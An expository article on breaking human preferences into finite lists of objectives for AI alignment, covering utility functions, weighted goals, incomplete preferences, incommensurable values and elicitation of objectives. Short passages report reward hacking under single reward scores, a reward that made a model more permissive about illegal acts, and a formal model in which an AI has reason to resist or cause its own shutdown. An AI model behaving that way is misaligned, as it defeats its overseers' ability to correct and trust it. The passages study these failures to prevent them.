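# Breaking human preferences into a finite set of objectives for AI alignment

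## Outcomes, preferences and objectives

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want them to. People care about many features of the future, but an AI system can learn only from a limited description of them. One way to write that description is to break human preferences into a finite list of objectives. Each objective is one feature of the future that people want, stated so that someone can judge it separately from the rest. A formula then combines these judgments into an overall evaluation. Economists and decision analysts wrote such lists long before anyone trained an AI system on them, for choices such as which of two jobs to take, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

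### Preferences and utility functions

An outcome is a way things could turn out, described in every respect that matters to the decision. For someone about to take a walk, the only outcomes may be "dry and comfortable" and "wet and miserable". To prefer one outcome to another is to judge it more desirable, and a utility function represents these judgements by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more desirable outcomes.

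The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holiday to show how utilities can be derived from preferences. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking, whether 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 99 and 100. To measure how strongly the traveller prefers one city to another, one offers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until it seems exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok sits three-quarters of the way up the scale, so its utility is 0.75 when Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary, so setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and represents the same preferences.

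Numbers of this kind make it possible to evaluate choices whose outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a walk without an umbrella has a utility of 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, and that a walk with an umbrella has a utility of 8 either way. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, going without has an expected utility of 7, which is less than 8, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the chance is 10 per cent, going without has an expected utility of 9, so the walker should leave the umbrella at home.

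A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that, between uncertain prospects, the person prefers the one with the higher expected number. Not all preferences fit such a function, partly because people may be unable to compare some outcomes. The numbers also describe only one set of preferences, so they can't be compared between people. Two travellers may both assign Bangkok 0.75 even though Cardiff, their first choice, is the dream of a lifetime for one and the least bad option for the other.

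### Objectives and how they combine

Someone looking for a flat usually asks about particular features, such as whether the landlord allows dogs, whether there is a garden and how long the journey to work takes, rather than comparing whole outcomes. A flat that allows dogs is a binary objective, which an outcome either meets or fails. A short journey is a scalar objective, which an outcome meets to a degree that can be expressed as a number. A cut-off such as "under thirty minutes" turns a scalar objective into a binary one, but journeys of five and twenty-nine minutes then count as equally good.

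The combination rule is the formula that turns the results on all the objectives into one evaluation or ranking. Many rules give each objective a weight, which is how much meeting that objective adds to the evaluation. For a scalar objective, the weight applies to a stated range of results. For example, cutting the journey from an hour to ten minutes might add five points. The additive rule sums the weighted results.

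An additive rule cannot represent interactions, in which the value of meeting one objective depends on whether the outcome also meets another. A garden is worth more to a dog owner if the landlord allows the dog, and less if there is a park across the road, since the park serves many of the same purposes. Most of the difficulty in combining objectives comes from interactions.

### Why break preferences up for an AI system

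Developers often train language models on a single score. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers as those people would, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that the score leaves out why a person prefers an answer, which may be because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or just shorter. A model trained on this score can learn what pleases people on average without learning what to do when a reassuring answer is false.

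They accept single scores in some cases, such as whether a program passes its tests or a player wins a game. They think one number is enough when the objectives behind it are measurable, comparable on one scale and stable across contexts, and when it is legitimate to trade one against another. They deny that such trades are always legitimate. A helpful answer that leaks someone's private data, for example, does not become acceptable by being more helpful. This objection to a single score applies equally to a weighted sum of separate objectives. Separating the objectives makes the trade visible, but the rule for combining them determines whether it is allowed.

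The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) links two known training failures to the single score. In the first, which researchers call the alignment tax, training improves whichever component of the score is easiest to raise while others get worse. For example, answers may become more complete but less concise. In the second, called reward hacking, the model finds a shortcut that raises the score without improving its answers.

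Separate objectives make an AI's evaluation easier to check and dispute. Suppose an AI adviser scores one transport plan at 71 and another at 64. A councillor who disagrees with the scores can't tell which part of the evaluation to challenge. If the adviser instead reports that the first plan shortens journeys, raises fares and closes two rural stops, a transport engineer can predict the journey times without any opinion about fares, and anyone can check a year later whether the stops closed. Someone who thinks the evaluation gives rural stops too little weight can dispute that weight and accept the rest.

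Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, offer the most direct evidence that a score can come apart in this way. They start from a language model that has already gone through training, with copies saved along the way, and try to recover what the training rewarded. Their method, Obj-Disco, builds a list one objective at a time:

1. It finds the prompts on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
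2. A second language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed over the course of training, and proposes objectives in plain English that might explain the change.
3. The method picks the candidate that most reduces the remaining error.
4. Other language models then score answers using only the written description. The objective stays on the list if their scores agree closely with its own and if the trained model's results on it follow a regular trend.

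The cycle repeats until the list reaches the length the user chose. In tests where Chen and colleagues set the true objectives themselves, the recovered lists accounted for more than 90 per cent of the rewarded behaviour, and the method did about as well on popular open-source reward models. In a case study on safety training, it also found that the reward was unintentionally making the model more permissive in discussing illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected.

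A short list of objectives in ordinary language can approximate an opaque reward score fairly well, and reading the list can expose a fault hidden in the score. However, the 90 per cent figure measures fit to the reward model, which is already an imperfect copy of what people want. It also does not establish that a weighted sum of objectives is enough, because Chen and colleagues allow more flexible formulas too.

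When a list of objectives stands in for people's preferences, it may leave out something they care about. The formula may also combine the objectives wrongly, even when each one is good.

### Goals as a set

FCCC, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, formalised lists of binary goals in *Logical Foundations of Government Policy* (2020), a post about public institutions such as schools and transport systems. The post represents each possible future as the set of all statements that are true in it at all times and places. Statements therefore have to include dates, because "it is raining" can be true one day and false the next, whereas "it rained in Cardiff on 3 May 2020" is either always true or always false. A goal is a statement that one wants to be true, and a goalset is the whole collection of goals. A future satisfies a goalset if it contains every goal in the set.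 FCCC's later *The Benevolent Ruler's Handbook (Part 2)* describes this as the goalset being a subset of the future. To allow for uncertainty, FCCC attaches a degree of confidence to every statement and calls the result a forecast. The definitions strictly apply to forecasts, but they are easier to follow for futures that are certain.

A future is feasible if some plan would bring it about, and ideal if it is feasible and no other feasible future is better. FCCC then distinguishes two properties of a goalset:

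- A goalset is *aligned* if at least one ideal future satisfies it. (The word has no connection here with AI alignment.)
- A goalset is *ideal* if at least one feasible future satisfies it and every feasible future that satisfies it is ideal.

Alignment in this sense is a weak property. Even an empty goalset is aligned, because every future satisfies it, including the best one. A person whose only goal is a cup of tea may have an aligned goalset and still end up with a broken vase along with the tea. Achieving an ideal goalset guarantees the best possible outcome. FCCC observes that one can turn any aligned goalset into an ideal one by adding goals, without removing any.

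An example with two castaways shows why it is a mistake to judge goals one by one. Robinson and Crusoe, identical twins, need food and a shelter. The best outcome is for one of them to hunt while the other builds, and it makes no difference which twin does which. If each twin must spend his time on one task or the other, there are four feasible futures, and the possible goalsets are as follows.

| Goalset | Feasible futures that satisfy it | Aligned? | Ideal? |
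|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe builds | Robinson hunts and Crusoe builds; both build | Yes | No |
| Robinson builds | Crusoe hunts and Robinson builds; both build | Yes | No |
| Crusoe builds, Robinson builds | Both build | No | No |
| Crusoe builds, Robinson hunts | Robinson hunts and Crusoe builds | Yes | Yes |

"Crusoe builds" and "Robinson builds" are both sound goals, since each is true in one of the two best futures. But if both are on the same list, both twins build, and they end up with a roof and nothing to eat. A reviewer who checked the goals separately would approve both. A single compound goal, "one twin hunts and the other builds", can fix this. It is ideal on its own and leaves the twins free to choose their tasks.

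A goalset divides futures into those that satisfy every goal in it and those that do not. When no feasible future satisfies every goal, the goals need weights to determine which one to give up. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, give each goal a numerical weight and calculate the utility of an outcome by adding the weights of the goals it satisfies. Goals can be compound here too, so (p ∧ q, 4) means that making both p and q true adds 4 to whatever p and q are worth separately. Negative weights are used for goals that partly replace one another. In one example, an outcome gets 2 for achieving any one of three things, 3 for any two, and still only 3 for all three.

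### The running example: a city and its hospitals

An AI planner advises a city on how to run its hospitals. The city council has three binary objectives:

- **A:** emergency waits stay under four hours.
- **B:** no ward closes.
- **C:** the hospitals meet their budget.

An outcome can meet or fail each of the three objectives, so there are eight possible outcomes. In this example, the council's true utility for each outcome is given, but in a real case nobody knows it in advance.

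| Objectives that the outcome meets | True utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| C | 10 |
| B | 30 |
| A | 40 |
| B and C | 40 |
| A and C | 50 |
| A and B | 90 |
| A, B and C | 100 |

As in the holiday case, the 40 for short waits alone means that the council is indifferent between getting only short waits for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of meeting all three objectives and a 60 per cent chance of meeting none. In FCCC's terms, the three objectives together form an ideal goalset if the city can achieve them all. If it cannot, the goalset gives the planner no achievable target, but the utilities still rank the other seven outcomes.

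One formula yields the whole table:

u = 40a + 30b + 10c + 20ab

Here a is 1 if the outcome meets objective A and 0 if it does not, and b and c work the same way for B and C. The numbers 40, 30 and 10 are the weights of the separate objectives. The term 20ab is an interaction, which equals 20 when the outcome meets both A and B, and 0 otherwise. Short waits and open wards together are therefore worth 20 points more than the sum of their separate values. A hospital might well have such preferences, because seeing emergency patients quickly does them more good if there is a ward bed to send them to. The budget does not interact with the other objectives, so meeting it always adds 10 points.

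Uckelman and colleagues prove that a formula of this type is unique if its compound goals only combine the achievement of several objectives and never include the failure of one. Only one set of numbers therefore produces these eight utilities, and it includes the 20. The council cannot remove the interaction by choosing different weights for the three separate objectives.

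## When a finite list can represent preferences

A utility function with a highest and a lowest value is easy to approximate with some finite list of objectives. After rescaling the function so that utilities run from 0 to 1, we can choose any number n and define n binary objectives of the form "utility is at least (k − ½)/n", with k going from 1 to n. The fraction of these objectives that an outcome meets is its utility rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/n, which differs from the true utility by at most 1/(2n).

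With ten objectives, the cut-offs are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An outcome with a utility of 0.62 meets the first six and scores 0.6. No score differs from the utility by more than 0.05. For the council and its hospitals, ten equally weighted objectives reproduce all eight utilities in the table exactly, with no interaction term, because each utility is a multiple of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

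The list is still useless, because an official can't judge whether an outcome meets "utility is at least 0.85" without already knowing that short waits and open wards are together worth 90 points. The interaction is now hidden in the objectives instead of stated in the formula. To predict whether a policy would meet the objective, a planner would still have to predict waits, ward closures and spending, and then calculate the utility.

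*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with utility functions themselves. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values an apple more than an orange could explain her purchases, but so could one that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases, which doesn't help predict what she will buy tomorrow.

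A useful list needs objectives, such as "no ward closes", that people can state, judge and predict without already knowing the utility function. The list must also distinguish outcomes that differ in value. Any combination rule gives the same value to two outcomes with the same results on every objective, so an exact representation is possible only if such outcomes are always equally good. If the council also cared about nurses' pay, two outcomes with short waits, open wards and a balanced budget could differ in value, but any formula in a, b and c would give them the same value.

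### How many numbers the rule needs

The results on n binary objectives can combine in 2ⁿ ways, and a full table assigns a number to each combination. An additive rule needs only a weight for each objective and a starting value for an outcome that meets none of them, which is n + 1 numbers. Allowing an interaction between every pair of objectives adds n(n − 1)/2 more numbers.

| Number of objectives | Additive rule | Rule with all pairwise interactions | Full table |
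|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

The choice hardly matters with three objectives. With twenty, someone could settle 21 numbers in an afternoon or 211 in a few days, but filling in the full table would take almost six years at one judgement a minute, eight hours a day, every day.

Whether a smaller rule is enough depends on how the objectives interact. Uckelman and colleagues work out which utility functions each kind of weighted goal can express. Goals that each concern a single objective can express all additive functions and no others. If goals may also join two objectives with "and", they can express all functions whose interactions involve at most two objectives, and no others. Goals that may join any number of objectives can express every utility function over the list.

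Their proof also gives a way to calculate each weight from the table. The weight for a pair is the utility of meeting both objectives, minus the utility of meeting each one alone, plus the utility of meeting neither. For short waits and open wards, this gives 90 − 40 − 30 + 0 = 20. The other two pairs give zero. For all three objectives together, the signs alternate in the same way, giving 100 − 90 − 50 − 40 + 40 + 30 + 10 − 0 = 0.

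Requiring positive weights limits which preferences the goals can express. If goals use only "and", this requirement rules out objectives that partly replace each other, since these need negative weights. Suppose a garden is worth 6 to a tenant, a park across the road is worth 5, and the two together are worth 7. With "and" alone, the formula is 6 for the garden, 5 for the park, and −4 for having both. With "or" available, three goals with positive weights give the same values: 5 for a garden or a park, 1 for a garden, and 1 for both. Uckelman and colleagues show that goals built from "and" and "or" with positive weights can express every utility function that never falls below zero and never decreases when an outcome meets an extra objective.

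The choice of goals can also greatly affect the length of the formula. For example, a city with twenty clinics might care only whether at least one is open tonight. One goal can express this if goals can use "or". If they can use only "and", the formula needs 1,048,575 goals, one for every non-empty set of clinics, with a weight of 1 for sets with an odd number of clinics and −1 for the rest. If the city instead needs all twenty clinics open, the formula takes one goal with "and" but more than a million with only "or". Allowing "not" alongside "and" shortens the first formula to two goals, one that always awards a point and one that takes it away if every clinic is closed.

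A large number of interactions can therefore be a sign of badly chosen objectives. Replacing the twenty separate clinics on the list with "at least one clinic is open", which is easy to state and check, removes the interactions. The compound goal for the two castaways worked the same way.

A compact formula can still be hard to use. Uckelman and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether any combination of results reaches a given utility. This is easy if each goal concerns one objective, because each objective can be settled separately. It is also easy if meeting more objectives never hurts and every combination is possible, because one only has to check the combination that meets them all. But once goals can join pairs of objectives and weights can be negative, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the list grows. Twenty objectives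 pose no difficulty, because a computer can quickly check all of the roughly one million combinations, but two hundred might.

These results take the utility function as given. Uckelman and colleagues set aside the questions of how closely weighted goals match the way people think about what they want and how easy it would be to get the weights by asking people.

### Preferences that leave pairs unranked

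So far every outcome has had a single utility, which means the council can compare any two outcomes. The assumption that people can always do this is called completeness, and economists have long doubted it. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes Robert Aumann's 1962 remark that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He thought even a perfectly rational person might have no preference between two options without considering them equally good.

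A set of utility functions can represent such preferences. One prospect is at least as good as another if every function in the set assigns it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which prospect is better, the two are unranked. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests picturing the decision maker as several agents, each with its own utility function.

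Suppose the utilities in the council's table belong to one councillor, and a second councillor cares more about money. Her utility function is 25a + 25b + 40c + 10ab.

| Outcome meets | First councillor | Second councillor |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 40 |
| A | 40 | 25 |
| A and B | 90 | 60 |

Both councillors prefer short waits and open wards to a balanced budget alone, so the council does too. They disagree about whether short waits alone are better than a balanced budget alone, so the council has no ranking of that pair. This differs from a tie, in which any small improvement to one option would make it the better one. Adding a 5 per cent chance that the wards stay open raises the value of the balanced budget to 11.5 for the first councillor and 41.25 for the second, but they still disagree.

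Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent preferences between uncertain prospects if those preferences meet a few conditions. The preferences must be transitive, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, must not change which of the two is preferred. And a preference that holds at odds ever closer to some limit must also hold at the limit. These are nearly the standard conditions for an ordinary utility function, without completeness.

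This makes gaps in preferences much less of a problem for lists of objectives. The two councillors use the same three objectives and differ only in their weights, so the planner needs a second set of weights but no new objectives. However, the theorem puts no limit on the number of utility functions, and some preferences require infinitely many.

When outcomes are certain, the number of objectives required is the ranking's order dimension, a concept Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941. The dimension of an incomplete ranking is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons it contains. For example, the council might consider only the first two objectives, short waits and open wards, and say only that meeting more of them is better. Then meeting both is best and meeting neither is worst, but short waits alone and open wards alone are unranked. Two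 complete rankings capture this, one with short waits alone above open wards alone and the other with the reverse. A single complete ranking would have to put one above the other, so the dimension is two.

The number of complete rankings needed can grow with the number of outcomes. Take the three outcomes that meet exactly one of the council's objectives, A, B and C, and the three that meet exactly two. Suppose again that one outcome beats another only if it meets everything the other meets and something more. Then the outcome that meets only A is unranked against the one that meets B and C, so at least one complete ranking must put the first above the second. Likewise, at least one must put the outcome that meets only B above the one that meets A and C, and at least one must put the outcome that meets only C above the one that meets A and B.

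No single ranking can meet two of these requirements. A ranking that put A above "B and C" and B above "A and C" would be circular, because "B and C" beats B and "A and C" beats A. The six outcomes therefore need three rankings. By the same argument, with twenty objectives, the forty outcomes that meet exactly one objective or all but one need twenty rankings. No incomplete ranking of forty outcomes needs more than twenty.

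Each complete ranking works like a scalar objective, and one outcome beats another if it does at least as well on every ranking and better on at least one. In the hospital case, the rankings are easy to interpret. The first ranks outcomes by whether waits are short and then by how many other objectives they meet, and the rest do the same for wards and the budget. But someone who started from forty outcomes and a record of which beats which might find twenty rankings that correspond to nothing a person could name, the same difficulty as with the utility thresholds.

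### Values without a common measure

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the project on more basic grounds. They argue that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. They imagine someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She can see which option is better for freedom and which is better for security, but it may make no sense to ask which is better overall. They also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions represent human preferences only approximately at best.

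This is mainly an objection to adding the values into a single total. Their own suggestions keep the separate values but change how they are combined. An AI system could keep a list of scores instead of a total, or give each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. It could also use a conditional preference network, which records statements such as "if the wards stay open, shorter waits are better, other things being equal". They model human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value, then compares the values where possible, and finally chooses, perhaps with some options still unranked. A list of objectives fits the first stage well.

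Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' second objection is that treating objectives such as helpfulness, honesty and beauty as simple features, ready to be fed into a utility function, ignores most of what these concepts involve. People use such concepts in their reasons for preferring things. Philosophers call them thick concepts, meaning that they describe and evaluate at the same time. Deciding whether an action is helpful means working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with everything already known in the field.

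A finite list of objectives can represent someone's preferences over the outcomes that people have judged and still give poor guidance about other outcomes. An objective arguably needs only a reliable final judgement, however complicated the reasoning behind it. For example, a panel of experts can judge whether a paper is novel without a formula for novelty. But a yes or no leaves out the experts' reasons, and an AI system may need those reasons in a case that the panel has never considered.

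### Impossible combinations of principles

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making important decisions about people's lives should not have an exact utility function. He relies on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unpleasant conclusions. One is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Another is that adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many people who are almost as happy as everyone else.

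The first conclusion follows from maximising total wellbeing, and the second can follow from maximising the average. Eckersley argues that putting both objectives on the list with weights may not solve the problem. Weights that seem reasonable for the present population may stop working if technology makes a far larger one possible, because the total then far outweighs the average. More complicated formulas have a similar problem. Learning the formula from human judgements doesn't help either, since any complete ranking an AI system learns must violate one of the principles.

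The theorems show that certain principles, each attractive, cannot all be part of one consistent ranking. They do not show that a list fails to represent someone's preferences, because a person could give up one of the principles, and some philosophers do accept the first conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system while people disagree so much about it.

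He prefers to leave some comparisons open, and he proves how many must be. In the simplest case, three principles require that Y is better than X, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z. If only the last comparison is left open, the first two still imply that Z is better than X, so that comparison isn't really open. At least two of the three must therefore be left open. Alternatively, an AI system could assign probabilities to rankings, such as a 70 per cent probability that one outcome is better than another.

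Both approaches let an AI system acknowledge a conflict between objectives without inventing an exchange rate for it, but the system still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for an option that is clearly better, and admits that none is ideal.

People who compare answers to train a language model usually have to pick one, even if they find the answers impossible to compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that these people may then pick at random, and choose differently when they see the same pair again. A system that assumes complete preferences would treat them as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this matters for safety in a model of an AI assistant that learns a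 person's preferences and decides whether to let that person overrule it. The assistant always defers to a fully rational person, but it defers to someone who seems less than rational only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what they want.

### Priorities that no amount can outweigh

Benavoli and colleagues also want AI systems to have non-Archimedean preferences, in which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a more important one. Ordinary utility functions rule this out. In the holiday example, they imply that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. For someone with an absolute priority, there may be no such lottery, however favourable the odds.

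The main example from Benavoli and colleagues is an AI system that should shut down when told to, neither prevent nor cause that instruction, and otherwise do its job well. Suppose a user's preference about whether the system stays on is independent of everything else, including whether the user has told it to shut down. The utility is then a simple sum, and staying on is either always better or always worse than shutting down. A system that maximises this sum will have a reason to resist shutdown or to cause it. They therefore make the value of staying on depend on the instruction, which is an interaction in the sense used for the hospitals. They also give obeying the instruction absolute priority over the task.

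No finite weight can give one objective absolute priority over another when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 100 points and finishing the task is worth 1. A system that maximises expected utility would accept a 0.9 per cent risk of disobeying if that were the only way to finish the task. Raising the weight to 10,000 reduces the acceptable risk but does not eliminate it. A lexicographic rule does give absolute priority, because it compares options on the most important objective first and considers the next only if there is a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

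A finite list can therefore express absolute priorities if its combination rule isn't a sum. But a system that strictly followed such a rule would abandon any task to reduce the risk of disobedience from one in a billion to zero. Since almost everything a system does might change that risk slightly, the less important objectives would rarely affect its choices.

### Preferences made up on the spot

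A list also seems to assume that people already have the preferences it represents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they need to choose. Before that, a person may have only partial preferences, each comparing two situations in a single respect. For example, someone who would rather be rich than poor, and generous than stingy, may never have considered how much money he would give away.

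A person's behaviour isn't enough to determine his preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that actions alone cannot distinguish someone who pursues his preferences from someone who consistently acts against them, even if one favours the simpler explanation.

The fragments of a person's preferences can still be combined into an evaluation. A simple method weights each fragment by how strongly he holds it, adjusts the weights to reflect his views about his own preferences, and adds up the results. If he thinks that doing very badly in one respect would spoil everything else, the method can give the most weight to the lowest score. But different methods will give different evaluations, and he might reasonably endorse several of them. There may then be no single true utility function to compare the list with.

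### Wholes and their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A beautiful object that nobody sees may have little value, and so may awareness on its own, but someone's enjoyment of the object can be very valuable. Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that the same feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if you stole the book from the library.

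Interaction terms can represent both views. In the council's formula, a follower of Moore would say that short waits are worth 40, open wards are worth 30, and the combination adds 20. A follower of Dancy might say that short waits are worth 40 when wards close and 60 when they stay open. They would disagree about where the value lies but use the same formula and get the same eight utilities. Uckelman and colleagues showed that, for a fixed list, some set of weighted goals can always represent the utilities.

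Dancy can still deny that the list ever ends. The book may be stolen, its owner may have asked me to pass it on, or it may contain instructions for a crime that he is about to commit. If new circumstances can always change the importance of the old ones, every finite list leaves some out. Even if n circumstances covered everything, the list might need a separate number for each of their 2ⁿ combinations.

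In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's theory of preferences, a person compares options by the properties that matter to her at the time. If two options have the same ones, she is indifferent between them. Otherwise she weighs one set of properties against the other, and her ranking of the sets need not come from adding up a separate value for each property. When a new property begins to matter to her, her preference between two options that both lack it stays the same.

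This also explains how someone can make up a preference on the spot without choosing arbitrarily. Suppose councillors ignore the distance to the nearest hospital until a resident describes an hour-long ambulance journey. Their preferences between plans may change because they now consider another property, even though they weigh sets of properties just as before. A list of objectives can represent their preferences at each stage. But the earlier list did not include distance, and the planner could not have inferred from their preferences at the time that it should be added.

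## Finding the objectives and wording them

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, have methods for identifying objectives in advance. With these, councillors can discover that distance matters to them before a resident's ambulance journey makes it obvious. The best-known method is Ralph Keeney's value-focused thinking, in which people work out what they want before they compare the options.

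### From a wish to an objective

The procedure starts with people writing a long, untidy list of what they would wish for if nothing stood in the way, what they fear, and what they like and dislike about the options they already know. For example, a councillor might write "hire more emergency doctors".

An analyst asks her why that matters, and she replies that doctors would see patients sooner. Asked again, she says that nobody should have to sit in pain for half the night. If she would want this even if nothing else followed from it, it is an end in itself, and the analyst can stop asking.

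*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) calls an end of this kind a fundamental objective. A means objective matters because it helps achieve something else. The same words can describe either. "Increase my knowledge" is a means for a student who only wants a higher salary, and an end for one who enjoys knowing things. Hiring doctors is clearly a means, because if the city hired twenty and waits stayed just as long, the councillor would have gained nothing she wanted.

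Repeatedly asking why an objective matters eventually leads to the answer "so that people live good lives", which doesn't help to compare hospital plans because so much else affects how people's lives go. Bond and colleagues therefore define a fundamental objective as an end for the situation at hand, so the council can reasonably stop at short waits. But if it stops there, it has to account for an interaction. Short waits and open wards both help patients to recover, which is partly why they are worth 20 points more together than separately. If the council listed recovery itself, it might not need the interaction, but the planner would then have to predict how many patients recover, which is much harder than predicting waits.

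The next step is to remove duplicates. Other councillors may have written "shorter queues", "nobody left on a trolley" and "quicker triage", and asking the same questions about each of these leads to the same end. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) advise groups to merge everyone's lists, drop the repeats and agree on common terms for what remains.

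Finally, each objective needs a measure. "Emergency waits stay under four hours" is ambiguous, because one official may take it to mean every patient's wait and another the average, and the wait could be measured from the ambulance or from the reception desk. "Over the calendar year, the average time from reaching reception to seeing a doctor is under four hours" is less ambiguous. One way to test the wording is to imagine a reader who will know every fact about the hospitals at the end of the year but has no opinions about them. The wording needs more work if she would still have to ask what the council meant.

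"Good emergency care" fails this test. One forecaster might give it a 70 per cent chance and another 40 per cent because they disagree about what counts as good, even though they expect the same waits, staffing and death rates. At the end of the year, no record could show which forecaster was right. An AI system that learned from their judgements would learn how each of them uses the word "good" as well as what they expect of hospitals.

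### What people leave off their own lists

This procedure can only sort the wishes that people think of. Bond and colleagues tested how many objectives people miss by asking business students about decisions they had recently made or were about to make. Each student first listed every objective that seemed relevant. They then ticked all the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about thirty, and marked which of these they had already written down.

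| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked as relevant | Ticked but not named beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 (56%) |
| Weekend executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 (53%) |

The students choosing internships were in the middle of that decision. They had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, and still missed just over half of their objectives. Keeney found a similar pattern among twelve executives when he helped a large technology firm set its objectives.

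The objectives that students failed to name were often important to them. Ticking a box takes little effort, so the researchers tested whether the missing objectives mattered by asking the executive students to rank their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of those students, 35 per cent had failed to name the objective they ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for those they had named. A decoy that nobody had mentioned scored only 2.9.

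People remember more of the objectives that matter most to them. In the first study, participants missed more than half of their relevant objectives but, on average, only 1.4 of their top five. The experiments don't show whether someone forgot an objective or formed it while reading the list. The second is a real possibility if people construct preferences when they need them. Either way, an AI system that relied on the person's own first list would ignore something they want it to consider.

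Bond and colleagues later studied why people miss objectives. They asked 94 students to list their objectives in choosing a poster, showed them what they had missed, and asked why. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 36 per cent said they hadn't thought hard enough and 49 per cent said they had focused on a few aspects and ignored the rest. The earlier data fitted the second explanation, because participants had named many objectives of one kind, such as those about job offers, and hardly any of another.

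People missed more relevant objectives when they were given examples first. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, some started with a blank page and others with four sample objectives, three of which concerned reputation or ranking. Those who started with a blank page missed 7.9 relevant objectives on average, and those given examples missed 10.8. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory experiments, where seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

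Asking people to try again worked better, provided they had a reason to believe it was worth the effort. In the last experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests. All but the first request began with a statement that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives and can find more if they think further.

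| Request | Objectives added, on average | Share of people who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed, with no explanation | 0.6 | 20% |
| Add any more | 2.8 | 88% |
| Add at least three | 3.1 | 87% |
| Add at least six | 3.9 | 94% |
| Add at least nine | 4.9 | 87% |
| Add any more, under four headings | 3.6 | 81% |

Participants rated the additions as important as their original objectives. Bond and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to double their first list. In a group, members should do this separately before they talk, because hearing other people's ideas can distract them from their own. All the participants were university students, some of them in business, and the experiments did not test whether longer lists led to better choices.

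### Lists written by language models

A language model can produce twenty objectives in seconds, so it might help fill the gaps. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert took six published studies in which decision analysts had developed objectives for an organisation or a public policy, and asked GPT-4o Mini to write objectives for the same decisions. They used both a simple request and detailed instructions, which explicitly told the model to leave out means objectives. They then rated each list from 1 to 7 on nine properties that Keeney recommends, and asked researchers from the original studies to review the ratings.

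The model's individual objectives were rated well, with medians of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 each for being measurable and for being possible to influence. Its lists as a whole were rated badly, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. Nearly every list had twenty items. Both lists for evacuating large buildings left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. The lists for self-driving cars included "minimise response time", which matters only because it prevents accidents, but left out speed and comfort.

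Means objectives caused much of the trouble, and the detailed instructions barely reduced their number. Ratings improved in only 15 of 54 pairs. The results were much better when Simon and Siebert also supplied techniques for thinking of objectives and had the model revise its list after an expert critique. In the two cases where they tried this, the lists shrank to six objectives and the redundancy ratings improved from 2 and 2.5 to 5, but completeness hardly changed.

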